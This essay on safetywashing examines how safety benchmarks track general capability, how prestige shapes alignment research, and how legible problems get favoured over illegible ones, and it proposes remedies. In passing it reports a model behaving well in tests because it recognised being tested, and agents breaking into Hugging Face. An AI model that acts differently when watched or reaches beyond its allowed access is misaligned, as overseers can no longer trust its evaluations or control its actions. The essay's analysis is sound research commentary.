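A hypothetical model that claims 60 percent confidence in every answer and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A second hypothetical model that claims 99 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time scores about 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. The overconfident model gets the better (lower) score because it is right more often. Across the real chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. A measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy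 had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy.

### What a high correlation does to a safety claim

Suppose a company announces that its new model scores 10 points higher on TruthfulQA than its old one, and calls this progress in honesty. The new model's capabilities score is also two units higher. If each unit usually comes with four more points on TruthfulQA (these numbers are invented), we would expect a gain of eight points from the increase in capabilities alone. The company's work on honesty could explain the other two, but if models often score several points above or below the trend, those two may be due to chance.

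Now suppose a researcher takes the old model, trains it with a new method and gets the same 10-point gain while its capabilities score stays the same. General ability can't explain any of that gain. A high correlation between the benchmark and capabilities therefore doesn't rule out a real safety result, but comparing two different models gives very little evidence of one.

BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions whose answers are given in the text. Its designers included these only for comparison with the ambiguous questions, and scores on the unambiguous ones had a correlation of 0.77 with capabilities. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had nevertheless reported those scores as a measure of safety.

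They suggest three reasons for safetywashing. Companies want to look responsible, especially when regulators are watching. Grant applicants describe capabilities work in terms that safety funders will like. The third reason, and the most relevant to prestige, is "safety by association", where people accept a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it. This is a form of Merton's Matthew effect, in which well-known scientists get more credit than others for similar work. A well-known alignment researcher can publish a paper that would look like ordinary capabilities work under other names, and students will cite it as an example of safety work.

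### How far to trust the numbers

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Scoring each model by a coin toss would produce a correlation near zero.

The sample was also small, with only 26 models, so a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. The real uncertainty is probably larger because several of the models are closely related. TruthfulQA's correlation is high even allowing for this uncertainty, but the true correlations of two benchmarks measured at 0.33 and 0.46 might not differ at all.

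The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, in which case a high correlation would partly reflect that training. The team's results for base models, which haven't yet been trained as chatbots, partly address this concern. Among these models, TruthfulQA still correlated with capabilities at 0.70 and MT-Bench at 0.64.

The strong negative correlations deserve more suspicion than they got. Because capable models do badly on WMDP, the team concluded that companies can't easily use it for safetywashing. But a correlation of −0.88 means that WMDP, too, mostly measures general ability, and a company could get an excellent score by releasing a weak model. WMDP becomes informative when someone removes the dangerous knowledge from a model and shows that its other abilities remain, which again requires testing the same model before and after the change.

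Some of the benchmarks were easy to criticize. Chatbot Arena ranks models by which answers users like, and few people who study deception would treat that as a measure of whether an AI can be trusted. GPQA's designers wanted hard questions for experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisor. Better models answer more of these questions, but that doesn't show whether a method of supervision works. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers judge these methods largely by accuracy on such questions, and that "scalable oversight" increasingly means ways of making models better at mathematics. If they are right, a safety term has gradually become a name for capabilities work without anyone having to lie.

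The paper's broadest conclusion is that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for choosing research. Its evidence is that verbal arguments on both sides of each topic sound equally good and don't predict the correlations. That is a fair reason not to decide by argument whether a benchmark measures safety. But theorists mostly worry about failures that no current benchmark captures, and the correlations can't show whether those worries are justified.

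The figures also date from 2024 and can change. ANLI may have measured something separate from general ability when its questions were new. Capability can also be mistaken for safety in another way. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, behaved well in tests because it was better at recognising when it was being tested. A correlation could show that newer models do better on such a test, but not why.

### Newcomers who want money and prestige

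Benchmarks are part of the problem, but prestige also changes who enters the field. Commenters argued about this in 2018 on *Taking AI Risk Seriously*, a LessWrong post in which another writer set out the researcher Andrew Critch's opinions. Neither side was speaking for Critch.

Someone asked whether the community had tried hiring skilled people who didn't share its values. One commenter replied that it should offer ordinary incentives such as feedback, popularity, citations and money. The commenter had first worked on alignment just to get attention on LessWrong, and said that Wei Dai, a respected writer on the forum, had admitted to a similar motive.

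Another commenter was happy for good work to bring status inside the safety community but unsure about serious money or status in the wider world. Too much of either would leave the field "swarmed with people who want money and prestige" who might not know how to contribute and would have reason to obscure which work mattered. The commenter credited Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, with observing that there are two ways to make AI safety prestigious. People can make serious alignment work prestigious or redefine AI safety as something that already is, such as making self-driving cars reliable. The second is often easier. Newcomers would then try to change the field to get ahead in it. The commenter did not say that the harm would outweigh the benefit.

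The reply was that AI as a whole had become one of the most prestigious academic subjects that decade, and progress had apparently sped up. Many startups driven by hype looked doomed, but the nonsense might stay outside serious research circles while serious people gained money and attention. MIRI itself was having some of its best years.

AI has advanced even faster since 2018, which supports the reply for capabilities research. The status-seekers may not have helped, since computing power and investment also grew enormously, but any damage they did was too small to stop the field.

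Whether the same would happen in safety research depends on how well people can check its results. In capabilities research, a bad idea tends to fail in public because the model scores worse or customers stop using it. In an invented example, suppose 15 of 30 safety researchers do useful work. Prestige then attracts 55 more, as in the earlier model with two pools of credit, but only 11 of the newcomers do useful work. Reviewers praise whatever they judge useful, and they may judge well or badly.

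| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 30 | 85 |
| Doing useful work | 15 (50%) | 26 (31%) |
| Share of praised work that is useful, if reviewers are right 95% of the time | 95% | 89% |
| Share of praised work that is useful, if reviewers are right 60% of the time | 60% | 40% |

With good reviewers, praise remains almost as reliable a sign of useful work as it was before the newcomers arrived. When reviewers are poor, most of the praised work is now useless, and a student who copies it will probably learn the wrong lesson. Even then, the prestige may have been worth it, because the field has 11 more people doing useful work than before. The danger is that funders and mentors will rely on praise to decide which work to support.

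The commenter who favoured ordinary incentives thought alignment research was unusually easy to evaluate compared with a builder's or programmer's work. Some of it is easy to evaluate, since anyone with the right training can check a proof, and ARC could rule out a proposal by finding one counterexample. It is much harder to judge whether a proof matters, as Open Philanthropy found when it reviewed MIRI's results. Safety research is probably closer to the bottom row of the table than capabilities research is, though some topics, such as resistance to attack, are easier to check.

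### When the leading researchers define good work

Another LessWrong commenter described how poor checking can sustain itself. If nobody can judge alignment research directly, people judge it by whether high-status researchers think it is good. Newcomers then do the kind of work those researchers approve of and adopt their beliefs. Those who succeed gain status and judge the next group by the same standard. The commenter still thought prestige was essentially what got useful work done, and didn't object to a status hierarchy as such.

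Alex Turner, a winner of the AI Alignment Prize, made related complaints about the forum community. He thought it had achieved almost nothing in alignment until about 2022, and that much of the meaningful progress had happened elsewhere. He suspected that "taking ideas seriously" often meant changing one's life to suit powerful people in the community. He also noticed people accepting each step of an argument but rejecting the conclusion if it was unpopular.

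*Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, lists several beliefs that the field inherited from Eliezer Yudkowsky and that Dai thinks did harm. One was that decision theory was the most important open philosophical problem in AI safety. This belief made Dai's existing ideas about decision theory look centrally important. Dai writes of having argued against it somewhat, but perhaps not hard enough because of that benefit. A less self-aware researcher might never have noticed this influence.

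This problem gets worse when a community trains, funds and publishes its own researchers. Transformer describes newcomers who can train, get funding and publish without leaving the field's "ideological island". Fellowships can also make it worse, because established researchers choose the fellows.

People with status in the field increasingly work for AI companies. One forum writer estimated that more than half of the field's talent was at the leading companies, and thought this shaped the general view of how hard alignment is. *What just happened?*, an essay on the field's recent history, says that the habit of justifying research by its expected effect on the world led to "extremely motivated reasoning", especially inside companies. The future could go in so many ways that researchers can nearly always imagine one in which their own project helps.

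Dai worries that the same thing will happen with newer problems, such as whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. Encouraging people to solve these could create a group whose income and social status depend on having good solutions. If the problems turn out to take decades to solve, that group will find it hard to admit this, and a pause in AI development will be harder to agree on. One reader answered that a long pause won't happen whatever these people believe.

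Prestige doesn't always protect weak work. After poor results in practical tests, Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly gave up much of the approach that had made interpretability fashionable, even though its members had a great deal of status to lose by saying so. But the more philosophical parts of alignment have few tests that could prompt a similar reversal.

### Problems that outsiders can recognise

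Even excellent, honestly labelled work could do harm if prestige draws people to the wrong problems. Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it. They are unlikely to allow the release of an AI while a legible problem is plainly unsolved, but may well allow it while an illegible one remains, because they don't see it. Solving the legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones.

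To see how this could happen, suppose a company won't release its system until it has fixed a known fault, which will take four years. A few researchers elsewhere need three years to solve a problem that the company hasn't noticed. As things stand, they will finish a year before the release. If prestige doubles the number of people working on the known fault and they fix it in two years, the release comes a year too early. (Again, the numbers are made up.)

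Dai thinks researchers and funders are also likely to neglect illegible problems. He doesn't discuss academic credit, but conference reviewers and prize judges are also outsiders who have to recognise why a problem matters, so they are likely to favour legible problems too. The more successful the prizes and conference awards are, the more they would draw researchers towards those problems.

The argument depends on leaders waiting for a solution before they release a system. One reader pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", a well-known fault. If the company in the example was going to release its system after two years regardless, the extra people do not reduce the time the other researchers have, and they make the system safer in at least one respect. Events in 2026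 suggest that companies will sometimes stop, as OpenAI did when it paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but pausing after an accident is different from waiting for a solution.

One reader worried less about timing than about solutions to legible problems making the illegible ones worse, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as the main example. Another suspected that many illegible problems are neglected because they don't matter, and that acting on the argument would move scarce talent from urgent work to "navel-gazing". Dai also attributes to Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the defence that researchers may have to solve the legible problem first to learn how to solve the harder one.

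Dai advises making illegible problems legible, which would be almost as good as solving them. Someone who succeeds should then consider moving on, because work on the newly legible problem may start to speed up deployment. That is hard advice for an ambitious researcher to take, because working on a problem starts to earn credit once everyone understands it.

### Possible remedies

Ren and colleagues want anyone who publishes a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capabilities. They also want developers to stop claiming safety progress unless a model's safety has improved by more than its general ability would predict. Reporting the correlation would take little work compared with building the benchmark, because the models and the other tests already exist. A contest such as SafeBench, which the Center for AI Safety was running when its researchers published the paper, could require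 entrants to report it.

Experience with similar rules is mixed. Researchers who build methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs commonly compare them on the same model, so that a stronger model isn't mistaken for a better method. But in research on how classifiers handle blurred or noisy images, early work proposed measures that controlled for general ability, and later researchers gradually returned to measures that didn't. Ren and colleagues conclude that a voluntary rule can't withstand the pressure to improve a popular score. They prefer benchmarks with the control built in, like the calibration measure that ignores accuracy.

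Anonymous judging makes it harder for famous researchers to get a capabilities paper treated as safety research because of their name. The LessWrong commenter who described the loop wanted contests in which judges compare two unsigned proposals point by point, so that merit would lead to status instead of the reverse. The Alignment Awards and ICML's 2026 awards already hid authors' names for part of the judging. Hiding names doesn't help if the judges all learned the same mistaken idea of good work.

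A comparison between a new method and a simple alternative, like the one DeepMind's team made for sparse autoencoders, is harder to game. A conference could require this comparison for safety papers, as reviewers often do informally for capabilities papers, but the rule would favour problems that people can already measure.

None of these rules would help with a problem that nobody in charge has noticed. In a follow-up post, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai suggests that it may be more effective to convince decision-makers that such problems probably exist, including some that their own advisers can't see, than to explain each one. A leader who accepted this would know that the absence of known problems wasn't enough to justify a release, but would still need a way to decide when a release was justified.
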